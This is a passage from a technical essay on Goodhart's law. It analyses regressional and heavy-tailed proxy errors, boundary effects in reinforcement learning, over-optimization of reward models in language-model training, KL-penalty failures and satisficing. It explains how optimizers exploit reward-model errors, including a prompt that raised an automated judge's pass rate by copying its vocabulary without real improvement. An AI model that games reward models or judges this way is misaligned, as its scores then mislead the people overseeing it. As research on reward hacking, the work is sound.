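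The option with the highest proxy value is therefore still the best choice, even though its true value will probably be lower than the proxy suggests. Garrabrant gives the same advice for regressional Goodhart, which he considers by far the most benign of the four kinds.

The advice requires more than independent noise, though. The rare error is also independent noise added to the target, but with it the highest proxy is often a bad choice. Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for the regressional kind excludes the rare error because it specifies normal noise.

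### Does the regressional kind belong to Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues for reserving the name "Goodhart's law" for failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure. If taller players are better on average, even at the greatest heights, then height was an imperfect measure of ability before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards. On this view, calling such a case Goodhart's law only restates the familiar point that people cannot perfectly optimize what they cannot perfectly measure.

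David Manheim replied by citing his paper with Garrabrant, which defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between a proxy and its goal. The paper treats the regressional kind as the most fundamental because every inexact measure diverges from the goal at extreme values.

As selection on a proxy gets stricter, the correlation between proxy and target can collapse among the selected options even while those options keep getting better. The proxy then becomes nearly useless for ranking them. With normal errors and an overall correlation of 0.95, the correlation is 0.79 among the top tenth of proxies, 0.70 among the top hundredth and 0.51 among the top millionth. The critic mentions this effect, known as range restriction, but doubts that Garrabrant meant it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that for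 independent normal variables the correlation goes to zero, though extremely slowly.

The critic has the stronger argument for someone who only has to choose an option, because a steady, predictable shortfall calls for a different response from a reversal, and using one name for both can hide that. Studying the two together is still useful, because "target plus independent noise" describes both the harmless normal error and the harmful rare one, and the proxy can have a correlation of 0.95 with its target in either case.

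Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* divides the subject differently, sorting the causes of Goodhart problems by the three features in its title.

### Heavy tails

When a proxy's error X is independent of the target V, whether the proxy keeps tracking V at extreme values depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove one theorem for when tracking holds and one for when it fails. Both assume this independence and concern the average of V among options whose proxy exceeds a cut-off t, as t grows without limit.

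In the favourable theorem, the average target grows without limit. It assumes that:

- V has a finite mean and no upper bound.
- The chance that X exceeds t + 1, divided by the chance that it exceeds t, goes to zero as t grows.

Normal errors meet the second condition because each additional unit of error is harder to reach than the last. The theorem also covers errors with a fixed maximum, so the rare-error proxy must eventually recover. But the theorem describes only the limit, so it can hold even if the proxy collapses between 3 and 11.

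In the unfavourable theorem, the average target goes back to the average of all options, as if nobody had selected at all. It assumes that:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is enormous, it is almost always because one of them is enormous. Log-normal and power-law errors have this property.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Precisely, for some p above 1, tᵖ times the chance that V exceeds t, divided by the chance that X exceeds t, goes to zero.

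Comparing two options, one with a target of 2 and one with a target of 0, shows why. To exceed a cut-off of 10, the first needs an error above 8 and the second an error above 10. If errors are standard normal, the better option is about 80 million times as likely to exceed the cut-off. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³, the better option is only about twice as likely to do so, since (10/8)³ ≈ 2. At a cut-off of 1,000, it is only 0.6% more likely. With a standard normal target and errors that follow the 1/x³ rule, the average target among options above a large cut-off t is roughly 3/t, or about 0.3 at a cut-off of 10 and 0.03 at 100.

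Exponential errors lie on the border between the two theorems. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider them with a target spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once an exponential error exceeds a given value, its expected excess over that value is the same whatever the value is, so raising the cut-off beyond 1 doesn't change the average target.

With power-law errors and the same target, they find that as the cutoff on the proxy increases, the average target of the options above it rises, then falls back to where it began. Among the options with the highest proxies, the correlation between proxy and target turns negative. Suppose the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³. An error known to exceed x then averages 1.5x. Among options with a proxy above 11, those with a target of 1 must have an error above 10, so their proxies average 1 + 15, or 16. Those with a target of 0 must have an error above 11, so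 their proxies average 16.5, and the worse options have higher proxies on average.

A proxy can keep tracking its target at extreme values if the target is heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the target and the error both have power-law tails and the target's is heavier, the correlation between proxy and target among the top options approaches 1, because a very large proxy value then almost always comes with a very large target value.

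They also suggest that, when errors have thick tails, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation, can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.95, that is about the top 32%. This is much too cautious as a general rule. With the rare error, the average target keeps rising until the selected fraction is below 1%, and with normal errors it keeps rising however small the fraction gets, so the correlation alone does not determine a stopping point.

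### When the error depends on the target

If the error is independent of the target, selection can waste effort but cannot, on average, do worse than a random choice. For any fixed error x, the proxy exceeds a threshold t only if the target exceeds t − x, and the average of a variable above any threshold is at least its overall average. This holds for every x, so it holds for the whole selection.

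Without independence, the average target can fall below that floor. If the errors in the rare-error example were just as common but affected only options with a target below −2, the correlation would still be 0.95. But options with a proxy above 5 would have an average target of −2.4, much worse than the average of 0 for a random option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every value of the target, but its tail is thickest where the target is worst. In that case, the average target falls without limit as the proxy cut-off rises.

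Dependence between the error and the target can make selection less effective even when it makes the proxy more accurate. Kwa and colleagues start with a standard normal target and an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 2. As selection gets stronger, the average target of the selected options grows without limit. They then remove the error from every option whose target is below −1 or above 1. Options with targets above 1 can no longer benefit from a large positive error, so they lose to options with targets between −1 and 1 that do. A footnote in their paper puts the limit of the average target at 0. It should be 1, because among the options that still have errors, those with targets near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high proxy value. Their point stands, because the average target no longer grows without limit even though the error is smaller.

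Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. They call Goodhart's law strong if the average target goes to its lowest possible value as the proxy rises. Their first result is for a target and an error that are jointly normal and may be correlated, and they conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect. A short calculation shows what this means. For jointly normal variables with mean 0, the expected target is the proxy times the covariance of the two, divided by the proxy's variance. If the covariance between target and error is c, the expected target at a proxy of m is

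m × (τ² + c) / (τ² + σ² + 2c)

This is still a straight line because the proxy and the target are jointly normal, so its slope is the same in the tail as over the ordinary range. The slope is negative only if c is below −τ², and in that case a modest sample from the ordinary range would reveal the negative correlation.

Their second result covers a light-tailed target and a heavy-tailed error that depends on the target. They give an example in which pushing the proxy further eventually harms the target, at a rate inversely proportional to the heaviness of the error's tail. The example shows that over-optimization can happen when the error depends on the target, but not how common it is.

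El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a case where a single wrong number causes the failure. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever the program has already shown. The proxy scores each version of the program with a model that underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions, proxy and target had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the best version's was 56,539. The scoring formula exaggerates the contrast because it awards up to 100,000 points for one recommendation that matches the user's taste almost exactly. A few chance matches can therefore decide which version scores highest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present the simulation as compelling evidence that the law applies in practice.

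Kwa and colleagues say independence seems to fail in practice. They suspect that this failure, more than heavy tails, explains why optimizing learned reward models can lower true quality.

### What shrinkage can repair

Shrinkage removes the average disappointment if the prior and the error model are right. It can do the same for the rare error, though the correction is no longer a fixed fraction. An option with a proxy of m either has a target of m and no error, or a target of m − 10 and an error. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it has an error are

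e^(10m − 50) / 999

The expected target is m minus 10 times the probability of an error. For comparison, the last column below gives the estimate of an analyst who knows the error's variance but assumes that it is normal:

| Proxy | Probability of an error | Expected target | Estimate assuming normal errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | almost 0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 96% | −3.6 | 5.5 |
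| 10 | almost 100% | 0 | 9.1 |
| 13 | almost 100% | 3.0 | 11.8 |

An option with a proxy of exactly 5 is nearly always as good as it looks. But options with proxies above 5 have an average target near 0, because almost all of them have erroneous proxies of around 10.

As the proxy increases, the correct expected target rises, falls, then rises again, so ranking options by it gives a different order than ranking them by the proxy. An optimizer that used it to search 1,000 options would get an average target of 3.2 instead of 1.4, as good as with a perfect proxy. The normal correction multiplies every proxy value by 0.91, which doesn't change the ranking, so the optimizer makes the same bad choices with slightly lower predicted targets.

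The prior does not need to have the right error rate. An analyst who thought errors happened once in a million cases instead of once in a thousand would start to distrust proxy values at 6.4 instead of 5.7, and would still reject almost every error. The damage comes from leaving errors out of the prior altogether, because no proxy value, however high, can raise a probability of zero.

An analyst can easily overlook the proxy's error, because a check of 500 random options has a 61% chance of finding none. If the check finds none, the proxy equals the target throughout the sample, so the estimated error variance is zero and shrinkage leaves the estimates unchanged.

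*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019) argues that a Bayesian estimate is free of predictable disappointment only by the standards of its own prior. Guarantees about the real world usually require the prior to include the true hypothesis. Demski considers calibration, which checks past estimates against outcomes, a better answer to regressional Goodhart, because anyone who has seen many estimates come out too high should stop trusting them. But calibration requires past cases, and extreme proxy values are rare. *AISC team report* (2023) adds that the best-looking actions usually lie away from the regions with plenty of data, so correcting their estimated values depends heavily on prior beliefs about the proxy's reliability.

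Demski was answering Stuart Armstrong, who holds that no Goodhart problem remains if people properly account for all their uncertainty. The rare-error example supports Armstrong's view, as long as the prior includes the error. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can list in advance the ways a proxy might fail, and Armstrong concedes that any such list may omit some human uncertainty.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a stronger conclusion for general-purpose AI systems. They argue that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default under heavy optimization, because the gap between what developers intend and what a system pursues is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome. The theorems don't establish that, since bad outcomes also require conditions. For example, the average target can be worse than random only if the error depends on the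 target. Their claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance is better supported. With one error in a thousand, the average target peaks at a cut-off of 2.4, and with one in ten thousand, at 3.1. An analyst whose sample contains no errors cannot tell which error rate applies, or whether there is a peak at all.

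## How true value rises and then falls as a proxy is optimized

In the last section, the target fell because a strict cut-off selected rare errors. The target can also fall when the proxy has no random error, because a constraint makes the optimizer reduce the target to raise the proxy further.

Suppose a plan has two quantities, x and y. Its true value is y, but the optimizer maximizes the proxy x + y. Neither quantity can be negative, and y can be at most 4 − x/2, so the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (8, 0) and (0, 4).

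An optimizer that starts at (0, 0) and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest will increase x and y equally until it meets the sloping edge. From there it can gain 2 units of x by giving up 1 unit of y, which raises the proxy by 1, so it slides along the edge to (8, 0):

| Plan (x, y) | Proxy | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (2.67, 2.67) | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| (5.33, 1.33) | 6.67 | 1.33 |
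| (8, 0) | 8 | 0 |

The best plan, (0, 4), has a proxy value of only 4. The proxy has the same formula on the edge as in the interior, but the optimizer can add x without losing y only in the interior.

Whether the true value falls depends on the slope of the edge and the weights in the proxy. If y could be at most 4 − 2x, the climb would meet the edge at (1.33, 1.33). Giving up 1 unit of x there would gain 2 units of y, so the optimizer would move along the edge to (0, 4), the best plan. In the original triangle, the proxy 0.4x + y also leads to (0, 4), and the true value falls only if the weight on x is above 1/2.

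### Policies on the edge of a polytope

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that reinforcement learning has the same geometry when there are finitely many situations and actions. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each weighted by its reward. The possible sets of frequencies form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, with a solution at a corner of the polytope.

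The path of steepest ascent starts as a straight line through the interior, then turns each time it meets a new face of the polytope. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by less than 90°, the true reward must rise before the first turn, but it may fall after any turn. In the triangle, the two directions differ by 45°, and the true reward would not fall if they differed by less than about 27°.

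Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 situations. Each proxy was a blend of the true reward and another random reward. As they optimized the proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure includes even tiny drops, and the rewards were random, so it is not an estimate of how often a designer's proxy would fail.

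They also derive a rule for stopping before the true reward can fall, which applies when the designer knows that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. The optimizer should stop when the next stretch would raise the proxy, per unit of distance, by less than sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. Below that rate, continuing would lower some reward within the angle θ.

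In the triangle, θ is 45° and the vector (1, 1) has length √2, so the threshold is 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance in the interior but only 0.45 along the edge, so the rule stops the climb at (2.67, 2.67), where the true value peaks. In the triangle with the steeper edge, the proxy also gains 0.45 per unit along the edge, so the rule stops at a true value of 1.33, although continuing would have reached 4.

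In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward, but its caution also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires a correct bound on θ. If the designer sets θ too small, the true reward can fall as far as it would with no rule.

### What happens to anything the proxy leaves out

The proxy in the triangle counted something worthless, but a proxy can also omit something valuable. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and a shared limit constrains them all, so raising one eventually means lowering another. The proxy always increases with the attributes it includes, but it omits at least one.

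If optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimizer could still improve the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included one.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the site starts with low values of both, and no attribute can go below zero (the starting values are illustrative):

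| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true value first rises because the site had neglected revenue and engagement. It falls once revenue and engagement exceed 5, because each further gain in them harms diversity and well-being by more than the gain is worth.

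The final loss here is modest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be arbitrarily large if the lowest possible value of some omitted attribute is low enough and the feasible states above any given level of true value form a closed and bounded set. The second condition means, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition. Without it, leaving an attribute out of the proxy can be harmless. For example, if the true value is a + 2b, the constraint is a + b ≤ 10 and the proxy counts only b, then each unit of a traded for a unit of b raises the true value by 1, without limit.

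The website example doesn't quite meet the conditions for unlimited loss, although it is presented as a case that does. A sum of squares acts as a resource limit only while the attributes are positive. Once diversity falls below zero, cutting it further would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the optimizer has no reason to push it that low.

One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant, and another is to change the proxy during optimization. The website's designers could optimize revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, then stop. They would need to observe all four and intervene before optimization goes too far.

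A proxy that includes every attribute can still fail if its weights are wrong. If the true value in the triangle were y + 0.1x, the proxy x + y would include both attributes, but the true value would still fall from 2.9 to 0.8 along the edge. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and identifies conditions under which maximizing a proxy can be catastrophic even though the proxy includes every attribute people care about.

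The falls in true value in this model, in the triangle and in Karwowski and colleagues' environments are all boundary effects. The proxies contain no noise, so the optimizer has no lucky errors to select.

### The first curves for reward models

Developers often train a language model on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then optimize the language model to get high scores from the reward model, which is a proxy for human judgement.

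Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimized against each proxy using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to produce answers with higher proxy scores.

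They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the new distribution of answers is from the original one. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

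For best-of-n, the divergence has a simple formula. Rank all possible answers by score and let u be the fraction that score lower than a given answer. Choosing the best of n makes that answer nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the chosen answers gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a divergence of 1.4 nats for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) presents it as an upper bound because tied scores can make the divergence smaller.

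With d as the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and its training data. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the score peaked at 100 answers, the whole gain would be gone at about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers and confirmed it with 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that don't train a separate reward model.

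Larger proxy models and more training data made the fall in gold score smaller. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. A penalty for divergence worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

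As the last section showed, independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute it to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, so the proxy learns to favour length and continues to do so after extra length has stopped helping. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it against other explanations, such as errors that tend to be larger for worse answers. The curves therefore do not establish a boundary effect, although they rule out the most harmless kind of selection, in which errors are independent and normally distributed.

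The gold scores also came from a model, so the curves leave out any gap between that model and what people want.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gain depends on the amount of training data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence in nats.

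They treat the true values of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain then has two limits. The first is that a divergence of K nats can raise the average by at most σ√(2K). The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and nothing is known about the rest. If a fraction p of answers is relevant to a given prompt, there are about 2pM useful candidates, and even a perfect ranking of them gains at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The smaller limit applies, so they recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of pM. Because p is hard to measure, this shows how K should grow but not how large it should be.

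They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but √ln M fit better in tests on the larger proxies with noise-free labels.

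More data therefore increases the gain only slightly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by 40%.

The formula predicts the height of the peak but not how far the true value falls afterward, and in the theory the true value need not fall at all. To show that the attainable gain is close to the upper limit, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that equals each answer's average true value given the comparisons. As with correct shrinkage, the expected true value of the selected answer then equals its expected proxy score. A larger budget cannot lower either, so over-optimizing this proxy would only waste effort. The theory concerns selection among noisy candidates and has no boundary that forces a trade-off.

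### Whether and where best-of-n turns down

The effect of a larger n depends mostly on the answers with the very highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *Whether or Where?* Let Q(u) be the average true value of answers whose score is higher than a fraction u of all answers. Q(0.99), for example, is the average at the 99th percentile. The average true value of the best of n answers is

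V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u from 0 to 1

With 64 answers, the chosen one is in the top 1% of scores almost half the time.

Suppose an answer's chance of being correct is equal to u, except that answers with the very highest scores are always wrong. The table shows how often best-of-n selects a correct answer:

| Answers compared | Top 1% of scores wrong | Top 0.1% of scores wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
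| 1 | 49% | 50% |
| 10 | 81% | 90% |
| 31 | 70% | 94% |
| 100 | 36% | 89% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 37% |

The defect lowers the accuracy of a random answer by at most a percentage point, so a test on ordinary answers would hardly detect it. Making the defect ten times rarer moves the peak from about 10 answers to about 31, but selection still fails eventually.

Gui and colleagues prove that V cannot have more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, comparing more answers never hurts on average. If Q rises and then falls, V has a single peak, which may be at n = 1. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect these results because only their ranking matters.

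Q can fall without any scoring error, as it does in the triangle. For plans drawn uniformly from the triangle, average true value rises to 2 as the proxy goes from 0 to 4, then drops to zero as the proxy reaches 8. A random plan has an average true value of 1.33, but the plan with the highest proxy out of 100 averages only 0.25. This fall is a boundary effect, but on a graph of V it would look the same as a fall caused by selecting plans with erroneous scores.

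On real data, Gui and colleagues found few failures. They tested 13 reward models on five public sets of tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as accurate as the average answer. All six exceptions involved writing Python programs. Only one clearly showed a rise and then a fall, with accuracy peaking at 2 answers and dropping 5.9 percentage points by 32. In three others, accuracy fell from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points, so choosing at random would have been better.

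The researchers also generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, accuracy did not clearly fall for any of them. When one of them, Tulu, saw only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 answers and was 6 points lower at 256. Accuracy no longer clearly fell when the researchers hid the question but kept the usual conversation format, so the changed format may have caused much of the earlier drop.

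An audit of this kind can set a limit on n. For each task, Gui and colleagues used half of the data to look for a bad tail and choose a limit, then tested that limit on the other half. Compared with always using 32 answers, this raised accuracy by 0.85 points on average, and by 9.2 points in the six bad cases. A gentler selection rule did about as well. An ordinary measure of ranking accuracy also predicted where a limit would help about as well as the tail did, so the main reason to look at the tail is that it shows which values of n are risky. The audit needs answers whose correctness is already known.

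### Errors that never cause a fall

Gui and colleagues also identify errors that make a fall impossible. Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent error, and the logarithm of the error's probability density never curves upward. Normal and exponential errors both meet this condition. A higher score then never predicts a lower true value, so V cannot fall at any n. This is more useful than a theorem about the limit because it also rules out a temporary dip. The rare error in the last section fails the condition because its distribution has two separate lumps, at 0 and at 10.

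If the true value also has a maximum, the average true value of the highest-scoring answers rises all the way to that maximum when errors are normal. With exponential tails, it levels off below the maximum, as in the last section. For example, if half of the answers are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and the error has exponential tails on both sides with a scale of 1, the share of the highest-scoring answers that are worth 1 levels off at 73%. With heavy tails, the average eventually falls back to that of a random answer.

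The average true value can come back down too late for a simulation to show it. In simulations with up to 512 answers, the heaviest-tailed errors produced a clear fall at every correlation tested. Errors from a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is almost normal, produced a steady rise, although the theorem guarantees an eventual fall. A rising curve is therefore no evidence about larger values of n.

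Normal errors are also harmful if they are larger for bad answers. Suppose half of the answers are good, with a true value of 1 and an error standard deviation of 1. The others are bad, with a true value of 0 and an error standard deviation of 2:

| Minimum score | Share of selected answers that are good |
| --- | --- |
| None | 50% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.5% |

A good answer needs an error of 4 standard deviations to reach a score of 5, while a bad one needs only 2.5. True value falls entirely because of selection for errors, with no constraint on the answers and no heavy tail. This might be what happened in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and it would fit Kwa and colleagues' suspicion that dependent errors are the cause.

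### Why a divergence penalty can fail

Developers usually penalize the language model's KL divergence from the original model during reinforcement learning, because the reward model should be more accurate near the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely when the reward model's scores have a heavy tail.

Suppose the original model's chance of writing an answer that scores above t is 1/t³. A new model can behave like the original nearly always, but with probability 10/t it writes one of the answers that score above t. Those answers average 1.5t, so the average score rises by about 15, whatever t is. The divergence, however, depends strongly on t:

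| t | Original chance of a score above t | New chance | KL divergence (nats) | Rényi divergence of order 2 (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.002 | 16.1 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 20.7 |

KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability for each outcome and weights it by the new probability. As t grows, the logarithm grows slowly while the new probability shrinks quickly, so the penalty almost disappears. If the extreme scores are errors and the true value has a light tail, the average true value hardly changes. The average score could rise by any amount with almost no penalty. If the scores were normally distributed, raising their average by 15 standard deviations would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

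Optimization is again selecting for errors, which mostly inflates the score rather than lowering true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist but not that training would find them. They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the true value grow without limit.

Researchers looked for heavy tails in two public reward models by scoring random text and answers from a language model. The scores mostly looked close to normal. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but the best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse cases.

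Best-of-n cannot exploit a heavy tail in the same way, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. The model in the first row of the table made some answers 10 million times as likely, so choosing the best of 100 could never reproduce it. (Quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options, have a similar cap.)

Rényi divergence directly penalizes large ratios of new to old probability. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the average ratio over the new model's answers. In the table, it rises as the KL divergence falls. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the average score for a class of heavy-tailed rewards. In the paper's experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to the gold score than KL penalties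 did.

The same approach gives a bound for best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers. If the chance of a score above t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ), the average highest score grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). Going from 10 answers to 1,000 can multiply this bound by 9 for a heavy tail with θ = 1/2, compared with 1.7 for a normal tail. The bound applies only to the score and does not rule out a fall in the true value.

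No measure of distance alone can show whether optimization is doing harm. Wahi points out that even a small change in a model's behaviour can exploit an error near the model's starting point. In one production system, a revised prompt raised an automated judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

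## Satisficing, weaker search and people working near safety limits

If optimizing a proxy too hard causes the harm, an obvious remedy is to optimize it less. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule uses geometry to determine when to stop. People usually limit their search by taking the first option that is good enough.

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, described someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The seller takes the first offer of at least that much, without waiting to see whether a later buyer would pay $25,000. Simon called the cut-off an aspiration level, and economists now call this way of choosing satisficing. He proposed it mainly because people's ability to compute is limited. In two chess positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play to find a good move, compared with about 10²⁴ to find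 the best one.

### The satisficer's own curse

Suppose every option is truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. A satisficer accepts the first estimate above 0.5. About 31% of estimates pass, and their average is φ(0.5)/Q(0.5), or 1.14. Since the options are worth 0, the expected disappointment is also 1.14. The number of options doesn't change this, provided at least one passes, because the satisficer stops at the first one that does.

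| Acceptance level | Options examined on average | Expected disappointment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1.2 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 44 | 2.37 |

Choosing the highest of 100 estimates gives a disappointment of 2.51, much more than that of a satisficer with a level of 0.5. But choosing the highest of three gives only 0.85, which is less than the satisficer's disappointment. With three options, a maximizer sometimes has to accept a low estimate, whereas the satisficer keeps looking until it finds one that reaches 0.5.

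Robert Marks named this overvaluation in *The Satisficer's Curse* (2013) and considers it more general than the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. Marks describes it for positive thresholds, but in this example even a threshold of −1 produces it, because rejecting the lowest estimates removes the most pessimistic errors.

A lower disappointment can also come with a worse choice. Suppose there are 100 options whose true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the errors are as before:

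| Rule | Average estimate | Average true value | Disappointment | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First estimate above 0.5 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.78 |
| Highest estimate | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.73 |

Halving every estimate would remove the disappointment under both rules, and the maximizer would still have the better option. Satisficing is therefore a poor remedy for errors in estimated value when the analyst knows how large those errors are.

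Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reach a similar conclusion from more than 60 years of research. Satisficing is typically inferior when people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but it can do very well when nobody can list the outcomes in advance. The proxy that is 10 too high once in a thousand cases shows how this might happen. Taking the first option with a proxy above 2 gives an average target of 2.3, while taking the option with the highest proxy out of 1,000 gives 1.4. An analyst who didn't know about the error would therefore do better by satisficing with a threshold of 2, but a threshold of 4 would give an average target of only 0.1.

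### The plant that needs only 90 tonnes

Satisficing looks better when the danger is misjudging what is feasible. Suppose the plant's operator needs only 90 tonnes an hour. The operator checks that the estimated limit is at least 90, then runs at 90, which is 10 tonnes an hour below the true limit. A maximizer would run at the estimated limit and exceed the true one half the time. The satisficer errs only by turning down the job when the estimate is below 90, which happens 0.6% of the time.

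All of this protection comes from the low requirement. A satisficer with an impossible requirement accepts a plan only when the model is wrong. If a customer wants 104 tonnes from a plant with a limit of 100, the estimate will still reach 104 about 16% of the time, and the plant will exceed its limit each time the operator accepts the job. With ten interchangeable settings to check, the chance that at least one estimate reaches 104 is 82%.

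When there are several constraints, a plan that meets even a modest requirement may have no slack in some of them. Simon pointed out that in a linear program, a minimum pay-off is one more linear inequality. Suppose the farmer asks for a return of at least 6,000. The plan (45, 45) returns 6,300 and has slack in all three resources, but (50, 50) also meets the requirement and uses up two of them. The satisfactory plans form a four-sided region, and every corner of it uses up at least one resource. A solver that searches by moving from corner to corner will therefore return a plan with no slack in at least one resource.

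The requirement may also rise over time. Simon suggested that aspirations rise when people easily find satisfactory options, so a plant that reaches 90 tonnes without trouble may soon have a target of 95. If the target rises until only the best option meets it, satisficing becomes the same as optimizing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) notes this for a program that learns by trial which options give rewards.

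### Choosing at random from the top fraction

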